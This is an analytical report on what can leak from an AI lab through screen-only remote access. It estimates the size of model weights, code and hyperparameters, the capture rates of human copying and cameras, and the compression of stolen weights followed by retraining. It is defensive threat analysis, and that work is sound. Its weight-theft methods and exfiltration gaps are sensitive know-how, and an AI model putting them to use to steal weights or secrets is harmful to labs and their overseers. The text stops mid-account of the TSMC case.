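# What can and cannot leak from an AI lab through screen-only access

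## What screen-only access blocks and what it leaves open

Screen-only access lets a user work on a remote machine by sending them a picture of its desktop and accepting their keyboard and mouse input, while blocking file transfer, clipboard and printing. It is useful to AI labs because much of what they own is information and their researchers do not always work in the office. If a researcher at home opens a file of training code in a session (a logged-in connection to the remote machine), she can read the code on her laptop while the file stays on a server in a data centre. What could she take away without moving a file, and what could someone else take by looking over her shoulder or breaking into the laptop?

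### What travels each way

Products differ in detail, but Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol is a fair example. According to Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements*, the remote machine composes the desktop image, compresses it and sends it to the endpoint, which is the laptop or terminal in front of the user. It transmits only the parts of the screen that have changed, and nothing while the user has the window minimised. The endpoint also caches pieces of the image, so some screen content does reach the laptop. The endpoint sends back keystrokes and mouse movements, which come to less than 100 bytes for most operations.

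The protocol carries files, print jobs and attached devices in separate virtual channels. Microsoft notes that each channel can be allowed or denied individually, which makes screen-only access possible. Screen-only access blocks drive, clipboard, USB and printer sharing. With drive sharing on, the laptop's disk appears as a folder inside the session, and a user can drag files to it. A shared clipboard lets her copy text across. USB sharing connects a memory stick in the laptop to the remote machine, and printer sharing lets her print a copy of a document at home.

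Derek_Su (2025) announced in *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop* that Microsoft's rented desktops would come with clipboard, drive, USB and printer sharing switched off, to reduce the risk of data theft. The change applied only to newly created groups of machines, and administrators can switch any of the four back on, so it is worth checking whether a given workspace has them off.

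The settings above govern only the link between the remote machine and the laptop. They leave a second gap, because the remote machine may well have its own internet connection. If the researcher can open a browser on it and reach her private email, she can send the file without it passing through the laptop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, cite a US indictment of a man who allegedly uploaded a large technology firm's proprietary information before leaving to start a company. Screen-only access prevents such an upload only if the lab also restricts where the remote machine can connect.

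Screen-only access cannot block the picture on the screen, because its purpose is to deliver that picture. An administrator can make the picture harder to copy. Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* describes a setting that hides the remote desktop from screenshots and screen sharing on the laptop. Microsoft warns that the setting relies on standard operating system features and falls short of digital rights management, the stricter copy protection that film distributors use. The setting does nothing against a camera, and Microsoft says in *Configuring screen capture protection for Azure Virtual Desktop* that there is "no guarantee" where someone photographs the screen. The display channel is everything that a person or device could learn or record from what the screen shows, and it stays open as long as anybody is working.

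### What there is to take

Four kinds of asset might appear on that screen. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Code means the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it. Hyperparameters are the settings researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the mix of training data. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build.

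These assets overlap more than their definitions suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights and raw datasets from their definition of an insight, but they point out that one training recipe can exist at the same time as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief who wants the recipe may therefore not need the code. The assets also range in size from a few sentences for some insights to 2 terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each.

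RAND (2024) set out five security levels for AI labs, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. Level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professional attackers, requires a lab to keep its weights only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops. Screen-only access is one way to let people work with the model while following that rule.

At Level 2, researchers may still copy weights between servers inside the lab's network, and RAND does not count dishonest employees as part of the threat at that level. The benchmark does not bar authorised users from reading the weights directly until Level 3. A lab could therefore meet Level 2 while a researcher at home has the weights file open in her remote session, which is why it makes sense to ask whether weights could leave through the image on her screen. Some labs did not meet even Level 2. In her talk *Security*,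 Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force working towards RAND's highest level, said that weights were still on researchers' laptops in some cases, though she expected this to become less common. This was her impression from dealing with the companies, and she gave no count.

A lab can confine weights to a server because hardly anyone needs to look at the numbers. No similar rule is available for insights, because people need to read code and design documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights completely is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

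### Capture rate and transfer time

A bit is a single 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, and one byte holds one character of ordinary English text or code. Engineers usually give network speeds in bits and file sizes in bytes, so it is easy to be wrong by a factor of eight when comparing the two.

The capture rate is the number of usable bytes per second that reach the person or device doing the copying. It differs from the connection speed. Microsoft puts the traffic for someone actively editing a Word document at 100 to 150 kilobits per second in the default mode, or roughly 12,500 to 18,750 bytes per second, but those bytes encode the screen image. A person copying the text by hand captures a tiny fraction of them, and a misread number or a photograph too blurred to read adds nothing to the capture rate.

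How long a theft takes then follows from three quantities:

T = S / (R × u)

T is the transfer time in seconds, S is the size of the copied data in bytes, R is the capture rate in bytes per second, and u is the fraction of the time, from 0 to 1, when copying is possible.

Suppose the researcher wants a settings file of 9,000 bytes. She retypes it on a second computer at 3 usable bytes per second, and she can do this unobserved for a quarter of the time she is logged in (u = 0.25). These figures are chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. Then T = 9,000 / (3 × 0.25) = 12,000 seconds, or three hours and twenty minutes of session time. Calendar time also includes nights and weekends, which can be added afterwards or counted in u from the start, but doing both would count them twice.

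If most of the file is standard and only 300 bytes are worth having, the same calculation gives 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. S is the size of what the copier wants, which can be far smaller than the whole file. Errors lower R, because any time she spends checking her copy reduces the number of usable bytes per second. The formula leaves out the chance that someone catches her, which may matter more than speed for a theft that takes months.

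### Who might be copying

Both R and u depend heavily on who is doing the copying, and three cases need separate treatment.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. She chooses what to open, understands what she sees, and can come back to it later. She can therefore pick out the 300 bytes that matter, so u can be high. She captures information at human speed unless she brings a camera.

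An onlooker has no account and sees whatever happens to be on the screen. This might be a stranger in a café, a visitor to the house or a person at a window opposite. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe looking over someone's shoulder as cheap and hard to detect, and cite experiments from 2016 in which hackers working with permission tried it at 46 companies in eight countries. They captured sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of attempts took less than fifteen minutes. This is good evidence that looking works, but it doesn't show how much sensitive information the hackers captured in each attempt. Distance gives little protection. The same report describes a 1980 case in which American drug agents used a telescope from across the street to read the labels on containers inside a flat.

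The remaining case is an intruder who controls the researcher's laptop, though the researcher herself may be honest. Every image she sees passes through the laptop, so hostile software on it could record those images accurately and at machine speed for the whole session. Home computers are a realistic way in. RAND traces the breach at the password company LastPass to a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. An intruder may know less than an insider about what is worth taking, but has less need to choose if the software can record everything.

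The categories overlap. An insider who installs recording software on her own laptop has the same capture rate in the formula as an intruder. How easily she could do that depends on whether she or the lab controls the laptop.

### Two claims about the screen

People who write about AI security make two claims about the display channel, and they pull in different directions.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, propose ways to give outside auditors full access to a model while making it harder to copy. They start from two leaks. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a firm with which Mistral had shared it. Meta's LLaMA had earlier appeared on a public message board a week after its announcement. They think that letting auditors only send queries to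 a model is too strict, because an auditor who cannot see inside the model cannot examine it properly. They suggest letting auditors work with the full model in a secure reading room like those intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand over their phones at the door and guards watch the exit. A less strict option is a locked-down laptop with no USB, printer or video output, which does little more than identify the user and connect to the lab's systems. They argue that because only a screen and a keyboard remain, copying becomes "much slower and more error-prone".

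This is plausible, but the source is an opinion piece and does not measure the slowdown. The argument is also hard to extend from the room to a laptop, because auditors must give up their phones in the room but can keep them when using a laptop at a kitchen table. What Volkov and colleagues call "human-bandwidth" access is limited to human speed only if a human does the copying. RAND relies on much the same idea at Level 3, where it would let engineers work freely with weights in a sealed room on an isolated network. It acknowledges that this assumes people can carry out little data in memory or on paper, and that keeping digital devices off those who enter may become harder over time.

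The other claim comes from later RAND work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who hold that insights can leak through "observable screens" because a few lines of code or a diagram might be enough to convey a valuable one, whereas weights are too large to leak this way. Thiergart likewise says that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. The support is mostly expert judgement, including a workshop and follow-up discussions with twenty specialists, and again includes no timed tests.

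The two claims are compatible. The auditors' proposal concerns the copying rate, R, and the claim about insights concerns the amount to be copied, S. When S is small enough, the time needed, T, will be short even if copying is slow. Either claim could still be wrong. A camera or a program on the laptop might copy from the screen at close to machine speed, and a few leaked lines might be of little use without the rest of the lab's code, data and computing power.

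## Working out how much data each asset contains

The transfer-time formula needs a value for S, the size in bytes of whatever someone is copying. Among the things a lab might display on a screen, S ranges from 12 bytes for a short password to 2 terabytes for the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which is the reference model from here on. The largest is more than 160 billion times the size of the smallest, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two is usually good enough. Counting the wrong thing and mixing up units are more serious mistakes. Sizes here are decimal: a kilobyte (kB) is a thousand bytes, a megabyte (MB) a million, a gigabyte (GB) a billion and a terabyte (TB) a trillion.

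### Weights: parameters times bytes

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights file, and they make up nearly all of it. The size of the file is therefore

S = N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits used for each. The 2 TB figure for the reference model assumes 16 bits each, a common precision for training. Developers often run models at lower precision to save memory, and the same model takes 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

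N has to be the total number of parameters, which is not always the number that developers advertise. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights anyone can download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 104 billion are active for each fragment of text. The model uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each fragment. The next fragment may need different experts, so a thief would want all 2.8 trillion parameters.

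Mistral Large 4 is almost exactly the size of the reference model. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4*, lists 1.05 trillion parameters, or 2.1 TB at 16 bits. Its October 2026 announcement, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, rounds the count to one trillion. The reference model is therefore a realistic size for a current model, but a parameter count alone is not enough to test the formula.

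Kimi K3 allows a proper test of the formula. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, so the formula gives 1.4 TB. The actual download is 1.56 TB, about 11 per cent more, according to Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Figures in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page by qtum, who publishes smaller versions of the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explain the gap. The experts hold 2,723 billion parameters in 1,347 GiB (a GiB, or gibibyte, is about 1.074 GB). That is 4.25 bits per parameter, because the format adds a scale factor for each small block of weights. The remaining 107 GiB holds the rest of the model at 16 bits, enough for about 57 billion parameters. The two parts total 2.78 trillion parameters, close to the advertised figure.

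The file size of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is less certain. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and has an "8-bit precision" tag. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a news report from the Chinese technology site IT Home, puts the weights at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Those figures exactly match the formula's results, so they appear to be calculated rather than taken from a real file. The same report describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training and some changed attention layers. The file should be close to 1.56 TB if Moonshot stores it the way it stores K3, or 2.8 TB if it uses 8 bits throughout.

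Adding up the sizes of the weights files is a more reliable way to size a lab's own weights than calculating from a precision tag. The listing for Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* has an 8-bit tag, and 128 billion parameters at 8 bits should take 128 GB, but the repository totals 267 GB. It may hold two copies of the model.

Failing that, the memory a model needs gives an upper estimate of the size of its weights. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists a minimum of 250 GB of GPU memory for a 123-billion-parameter model, compared with 246 GB from the formula. A 12-billion-parameter model needs 28 GB at 16 bits and 16 GB at 8 bits, compared with 24 GB and 12 GB from the formula. The difference is working space, which matters mainly for small models.

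### Why weights barely shrink without loss

A thief with 2 TB to move would want to compress it first. Lossless compression, the kind that a zip file uses, lets the recipient restore every bit. It gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones, so it works well only when some values are much more common than others. The standard measure of how far it can go is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

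Here pᵢ is the share of the data that takes value i, and H is the smallest average number of bits per value that any such code can reach. If all 256 possible values of a byte are equally common, H is 8 bits and compression saves no space. If one value fills the whole file, H is zero.

The usual 16-bit format for weights, BF16, works like scientific notation. One bit records whether the number is positive or negative, eight bits (the exponent) record its rough size as a power of two, and seven bits (the mantissa) record its value more precisely. In a trained model, most weights lie close to zero in something like a bell curve. Positive and negative weights are about equally common and the mantissa bits look almost random, so neither the sign nor the mantissa compresses. The exponent does compress, because most weights are within a few doublings of one another in size.

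*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) measured about 2.6 bits of entropy in the eight exponent bits, and found that only around 40 of the 256 possible exponents ever occur. *ZipServ* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, where the seven most common exponents covered more than 95 per cent of the weights. Adding the one sign bit and seven mantissa bits gives 10.6 bits per 16-bit weight. Compression can therefore shrink the weights by at most a factor of 16/10.6, or about 1.5, which would take the reference model from 2 TB to 1.3 TB. The method in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* comes close to this limit in practice, reaching 70 per cent of the original size.

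Better software is unlikely to compress the weights much further. *LCT* (2026) calculated that numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 have an entropy of 10.46 bits each. Real weights are thus about as hard to compress as random numbers with the same spread. The calculation treats each weight separately, so a program that exploited patterns between weights could in principle do better.

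The same approach works at lower precision. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives a limit near 4.67 bits for weights stored in 8 bits, which would take the reference model from 1 TB to about 0.58 TB. A 4-bit format has very few exponent bits, so compression should remove little.

A thief who already has an older copy of the model could reduce the amount of data further by taking only what has changed. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) subtracted successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a 6.74-billion-parameter model and compressed the differences. Late in training, when the weights change less, a difference shrank to as little as 38 per cent of its original size. At that ratio, an update to the reference model would still be 760 GB.

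### How far lossy compression goes

Lossy compression permanently discards detail. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 is lossy, but developers accept the loss when the model still performs well enough. They also need the rounded model to run quickly, which limits the methods they can use.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone stealing a model can accept a compressed file that is useless as it stands and repair it afterwards by retraining. The paper considers an intruder who has broken into a model server and is smuggling the weights out over the network. Its results on file size apply equally to theft through a screen, because the size of a file does not depend on how it leaves.

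The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and builds a list of typical groups. For each group, the compressed file records the closest entry on the list. The method repeats this process on the leftover errors between one and four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the lists and trains the model on ordinary text, then on examples of instructions and answers.

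Brown and colleagues tested this fully on Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before compression it scored 56.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, on which guessing scores about 25. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens (fragments of words), about 0.01 per cent of the text used in its original training. It then scored 54.9. The paper describes this as sixteen-fold compression with a 1.6 per cent loss. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is 13.9-fold compression, and the loss of 1.6 points is nearly 3 per cent of the original score.

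Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6, no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. A model compressed to the same size with AQLM, an existing method designed for models that have to run efficiently, scored only 23.5.

MMLU scores also understate the damage. The recovered model picked the right answer nearly as often as the original, but it was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, the task it was originally trained on. Brown and colleagues found that its average loss on this text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. That is an increase in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from about 27 to 40.

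A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. It scored 70.5 before compression, 65.5 at 3.01 bits, 61.2 at 2.26 bits and 48.5 at 1.5 bits. It therefore lost 22 points at less than eleven-fold compression. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the small model received, so the experiment cannot show whether the larger model is harder to compress or just needed more retraining.

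Brown and colleagues nonetheless suggest that large models may compress better than small ones, perhaps by more than a hundredfold. They base this on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter. That would be 160-fold compression and would shrink the reference model to 12.5 GB. But they measured only the average squared difference between the weights, and did not run full evaluations on that model to check that it still worked. The measure also falls when the weights are smaller, as they often are in larger models, so a low value is weak evidence. The strongest compression they tested on an exam was about 28-fold, or 0.58 bits per parameter, which lowered Qwen2-1.5B's score by eight points.

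The largest model in the exam results is more than a hundred times smaller than the reference model. These experiments don't show how much retraining a trillion-parameter model would need, or whether skills such as completing a long programming task would come back as easily as exam answers. Retraining would also require enough AI chips to hold the restored model in memory, which rules out some thieves but not a rival company or a state.

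Kimi K3 provides some evidence at frontier scale. Without any retraining, qtum reduced it from 1,453.9 GiB to 539.7 GiB (about 580 GB), or roughly 1.7 bits per parameter. Perplexity rose from 1.35 to 1.92. Removing 64 of the 896 experts in each layer reduced the size to 503.3 GiB with no statistically significant further loss. Storing the experts at 1.125 bits made the model unusable, but that format keeps little more than the sign of each weight and suits only models trained for it. The perplexity test was short, and 1.35 is so near a perfect score of 1 that the model had probably seen the test passages in training. K3 can therefore be made much smaller and still produce sensible text, but it is unclear how much worse it becomes at harder tasks.

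Kimi K3 also shows that compression ratios can mislead. Going from 1,453.9 to 539.7 GiB is only a 2.7-fold reduction because the published file was already close to 4 bits per parameter, whereas Brown and colleagues count from 16 bits. Sixteen-fold compression from that baseline means one bit per parameter, which reduces the reference model from 2 TB to 125 GB, whatever precision the lab uses to store it. Dividing the 0.5 TB version by sixteen would therefore be wrong. At the 1.15 bits per parameter they actually tested, the model takes up 144 GB.

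A lab can do little to prevent compression by altering the model. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model with a penalty meant to hinder compression, which became only 3 to 10 per cent harder. But compressing a stolen model requires someone to read the weights and run a heavy calculation inside the lab's systems, and Brown and colleagues accept that defenders might notice. For planning, 125 GB is a sensible, cautious estimate of the size of a stolen copy of the reference model, and 12.5 GB is a speculative one.

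### Settings, code, results and ideas

The other assets are small even without compression. A published model comes with a configuration file that describes its structure so that software can load the weights correctly. In MLX Community's *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407-4bit*, a copy of a 2024 model, this file is 717 bytes. The first of the fourteen weights files is 5.28 GB, more than seven million times larger. In another copy of the same model, Unsloth AI's *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407-bnb-4bit*, the configuration file is 1.21 kB.

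A model's architecture and hyperparameters are mostly names and numbers. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3 lists the architecture in a table of about 650 characters, including 93 layers, an internal width of 7,168, 96 attention heads, 896 experts and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. Such a table describes the finished model, so it omits the learning rate, the mix of training data and other hyperparameters that matter only during training. A lab is more likely to keep those secret, but they also take up little space. Two hundred settings at 40 bytes each, including their names, come to 8 kB.

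Code is larger. A training pipeline, the code that produces the model, might have 30,000 lines. At an average of 40 bytes a line, including indentation and blank lines, that is 1.2 MB. Both numbers are assumptions, which a lab can quickly replace by adding up the sizes of its source files. The total probably overstates what a thief would want, since much of a typical pipeline loads files, handles errors or calls freely available software. One unusual function of 50 lines is only 2 kB.

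Results contain little data. The benchmark table on the Kimi K3 card, which compares six models on 45 tests, is about 2 kB of text. An internal table showing which of twenty experiments improved a model would be even smaller. A 100-word paragraph describing a research idea is 600 bytes, at five letters and a space per word.

These sizes are for the text alone, and the files that hold it can be much bigger. The same paragraph might appear on a slide in a 5 MB presentation, and a screenshot of the results table might take 500 kB. Someone copying from the screen needs only the words and numbers, so S is still 600 bytes for the paragraph and 2 kB for the table. Using the size of the presentation would make the leak look thousands of times slower than it is. S does not measure how much the leak is worth to a competitor.

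### Two exceptions to "weights are large"

A thief can sometimes get the benefit of a large file by taking a small one, such as a fine-tuning adapter. To specialise a model, a developer can leave its original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, the adapter, to correct them. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the correction to a d × d table of weights consists of two tables with d × r numbers each, where r is much smaller than d. The adapter therefore needs 2dr numbers instead of d².

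If d = 7,168, the internal width of Kimi K3, and r = 16, the full table has 51.4 million weights and the correction has 229,376, less than 0.5% as many. If a developer corrected four such tables in each of 93 layers and stored the numbers at 16 bits, the adapter would be about 171 MB. With r = 1, it would be 11 MB. Real models have tables of various shapes and developers choose r to suit the task, so these figures show only the general scale.

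An adapter is useless without the model it corrects. If that model is secret, a thief also has to steal its full weights. But if a company has specialised an open model such as Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4, anyone can download the original weights, and the adapter contains everything the company added to them. The 2 TB figure is therefore little reassurance to such a company.

Passwords and keys are a more extreme case because a few bytes could open a file of any size, such as an encrypted backup of the weights, or a storage account that contains them. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, usually shown on screen as 64 letters and digits, and a password might be 12 to 20 bytes. The thief still has to reach the file, and a second login check or a block on outside connections may prevent that. Once a lab learns of the leak, it can also replace a key, which it cannot do with an idea. Replacing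 the key doesn't help if the thief already has a copy of the encrypted file.

The table puts all of these on one scale. Sizes for the reference model assume one trillion parameters.

| Asset | Basis | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 12 to 20 characters | 12–20 bytes |
| Encryption key | 256 bits, or 64 characters as displayed | 32 bytes |
| One-paragraph idea | 100 words at 6 bytes | 600 bytes |
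| Model configuration file | Two published files | 717 bytes–1.21 kB |
| Results table | 45 tests, 6 models | About 2 kB |
| Training hyperparameters | 200 settings at 40 bytes | 8 kB |
| Training pipeline | 30,000 lines at 40 bytes | 1.2 MB |
| Fine-tuning adapter | LoRA example, r = 1 to 16 | 11–171 MB |
| Reference model, 160-fold compression | 0.1 bits per parameter; no test that the model still works | 12.5 GB |
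| Reference model, 16-fold compression | 1 bit per parameter; nearest full test was on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 125 GB |
| Reference model at 4 bits | Formula | 0.5 TB |
| Reference model at 8 bits | Formula | 1 TB |
| Reference model, lossless compression | About 10.6 bits per parameter | 1.3 TB |
| Kimi K3 | Published download, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.56 TB |
| Reference model at 16 bits | Formula | 2 TB |

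## Estimating what a person can take by memory, hand or camera

After asset size, the remaining input to the transfer-time formula is R, the capture rate. For a person working without special software, R ranges from roughly one or two bytes per second with a pen to nearly a thousand with a phone camera. A pen is fast enough to copy a page of settings and a camera is fast enough to copy a whole training pipeline, but both are far too slow to copy the weights of a large model.

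### Memory

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people handle information at about 10 bits per second in tasks from typing to video games. They count only the information the task requires. A skilled typist at 120 words a minute hits about ten keys per second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

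Ten bits is 1.25 bytes, yet the typist's file grows by ten bytes every second. This gap matters for the formula because a person can exceed 1.25 bytes per second only when she can predict most of what she is copying, as with English or code. Model weights are close to random and hardly compress, so she can't copy them that fast. Other neuroscientists object that the estimate leaves out the fast, unconscious control of movement. They may well be right, but this makes little difference here, since a person copying data has to produce symbols.

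Memorising is usually slower than typing. Zheng and Meister cite a competitor who memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. The best time for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is about 13 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. Champions set these records using trained techniques on short tasks, and an ordinary employee would do far worse on random digits.

A researcher would remember much more of material she understands. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. When the position came from a real game, a master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. The master's advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. A researcher reading a colleague's training settings has a similar advantage. She knows what a normal learning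 rate looks like, so she needs to remember only the few settings that differ from what she expects. Twenty unfamiliar four-digit numbers contain about 266 bits, or 33 bytes, and she can look at them again the next day.

The case of Ana Montes shows how much a patient spy can take by memory. She was an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001. According to the FBI's published account, she never took paper or electronic documents out of the office. She memorized the details, typed them up on a laptop at home and passed encrypted disks to her Cuban handlers. The FBI's affidavit says agents searched her flat, copied the laptop's hard drive and recovered text she had deleted. She pleaded guilty in 2002 and received a 25-year sentence.

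Searching her bag at the door would have found nothing, but the volume she took was probably tiny. Even one 3 kB page every working day for sixteen years would have totalled only 12 MB, about the size of the smallest fine-tuning adapter in the earlier table. Her case shows the risk to ideas, plans and names, which an expert can condense, but it has no bearing on the risk to weights.

### Pen and keyboard

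Someone copying by hand isn't limited by memory, but copying is slow. C. Marlin Brown's handbook *Human-Computer Interface Design Guidelines* (1988) gives 22 words a minute for copying and 31 for text the writer already knows. At the usual five characters per word, 22 words a minute is 1.8 bytes per second. Code is probably slower to copy, since brackets and underscores interrupt the writing.

A notebook can still hold a valuable industrial process. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors indicted ten people over the transfer of Samsung's technology for DRAM, the working memory in computers, to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. Prosecutors say that a Samsung engineer copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, and that CXMT used the information to develop its own chips. If the notes held 600 steps of 40 characters each, they would total 24 kB and take under four hours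 to copy. The case also involved former Samsung staff who worked on CXMT's chips, so the notes reached people who knew how to use them.

Typing is about twice as fast. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues recorded 168,000 volunteers typing ordinary sentences. The volunteers, who came from a website for people interested in testing their typing, averaged 52 words a minute and left about one per cent of characters wrong. Forty words a minute, or 3.3 bytes per second, is a more cautious figure for someone looking back and forth between a remote desktop and a second computer. Reading aloud into a phone would be faster, at perhaps 12 bytes per second for plain prose, but dictating code means naming every symbol.

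All of these methods are far too slow to copy the reference model. To copy the weights as text, someone would first have to display them in a form such as hexadecimal, which represents each byte with two characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f. The 2 TB file would become four trillion characters, which would take about 38,000 years to type at 40 words a minute without sleep. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second, the file's 16 trillion bits would take about 51,000 years.

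### Screenshots and photographs

A photo captures a whole screen, so the rate depends on how much text fits on it and how quickly the user can move to the next page. A screen with 60 lines of 80 characters holds 4,800 characters, or 4.8 kB. At one photo every five seconds, which allows time to scroll and hold the phone steady, the maximum rate is 960 bytes per second. That is nearly 300 times the rate for typing.

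Real code doesn't fill every line. The 30,000-line pipeline in the earlier estimate averages 40 bytes a line, so a picture of 60 lines holds about 2.4 kB. At five seconds per picture, the rate drops to 480 bytes per second. Photographing the whole pipeline takes 500 pictures and 42 minutes, compared with 100 hours to type it.

A screenshot captures the same text as a photograph of the screen, without blur or glare. Unless capture blocking stops it, software on the laptop can also take screenshots, so no one has to photograph the screen.

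The table applies these rates to the assets sized earlier. It assumes uninterrupted copying (u = 1) and no time spent correcting mistakes. Adapters and model weights are in hexadecimal, with 60 full lines per picture.

| Asset | Handwriting, 1.8 bytes/s | Typing, 3.3 bytes/s | Photographs, one every 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph idea, 600 bytes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 picture |
| Function of 50 lines, 2 kB | 19 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 picture |
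| 200 training settings, 8 kB | 74 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 pictures, 20 seconds |
| Training pipeline, 1.2 MB | 185 hours | 100 hours | 500 pictures, 42 minutes |
| Smallest adapter, 11 MB | 141 days | 76 days | 4,600 pictures, 6.4 hours |
| Reference model, 16-fold compression, 125 GB | 4,400 years | 2,400 years | 52 million pictures, 8 years |
| Reference model, 2 TB | 70,000 years | 38,000 years | 830 million pictures, 132 years |

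The camera makes the biggest difference for the mid-sized items in the table. Copying a code base would take several weeks of full-time typing but less than an hour of photography. A camera also makes it possible, at least in theory, to take the smallest adapter. It matters less at the extremes, since a paragraph is easy to copy without one and 2 TB of hexadecimal is too much to photograph.

The eight-year estimate for the compressed reference model is less implausible than the 132-year one, but it assumes photography day and night. At 40 hours a week, it becomes about 35 years. Text is an inefficient way to show data to a camera, and a thief who can run programs on the remote machine might display the data more densely, as the next section discusses.

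### Turning photographs back into code

Someone with 500 photographs of code has to turn them back into text before they can run the code or search it easily. Older recognition software relied largely on the shapes of characters and worked poorly on photographs with tilt, glare or moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen's grid of pixels. Current AI models also use context, so if glare hides the middle of a variable name, they can often work it out from the same name three lines further down.

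*PaddleOCR-VL* (2025), a small open model from the Chinese company Baidu, had a normalised edit distance of 0.035 for text on OmniDocBench, a standard test of reading document pages. That means about 3.5 characters in every hundred needed inserting, deleting or replacing to match the correct text. Photographing the page made recognition only slightly worse. The model's successor, *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026), scored about 94.5 out of 100 on the whole benchmark, which also covers tables and formulas, and about 92 on a version with physical distortions, including poor lighting, bent pages and photographs of screens.

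An error rate of 3.5 per cent would leave 84 mistakes in an average picture of code and 42,000 in the whole pipeline. The rate for code is probably lower, because the benchmark includes newspapers, handwriting and complicated page layouts, while code on a screen is in one clean font. Even at one error per thousand characters, the pipeline would contain 1,200 mistakes.

How much those mistakes matter depends on where they fall. A misspelt function name usually stops the program, and an AI coding assistant can find and correct it quickly. A learning rate of 0.0003 misread as 0.0008 leaves a program that still runs but trains a worse model. AI models add a risk of their own because they tend to fill in the most likely text. If the lab's secret is one unusual line in an otherwise standard function, the model might replace it with the standard line.

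Copying errors matter much more in weights than in text. At one error per thousand characters, a copy of the smallest adapter's 22 million hexadecimal characters would contain 22,000 errors, and spelling and grammar would not help to find them. Some would barely change a number, while others would alter its exponent and make it millions of times too large. A thief could discard values that were obviously too large, but other errors would remain, so the 6.4 hours in the table is the time to make a damaged copy.

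### The TSMC photographs

The clearest real example is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips for other companies. In 2025, when TSMC was about to start mass production with its newest process, 2-nanometre, it discovered that engineers had been letting an outsider photograph confidential documents.

The outsider, Chen Li-ming, had worked at TSMC before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Focus Taiwan reported in *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) that he repeatedly asked former colleagues for technical information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Prosecutors said he wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines, which remove material from a chip during manufacture. 謝 (2026) reported for Taiwan's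 Central News Agency, in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, that the aim was to qualify the machines for TSMC's 2-nanometre production line.

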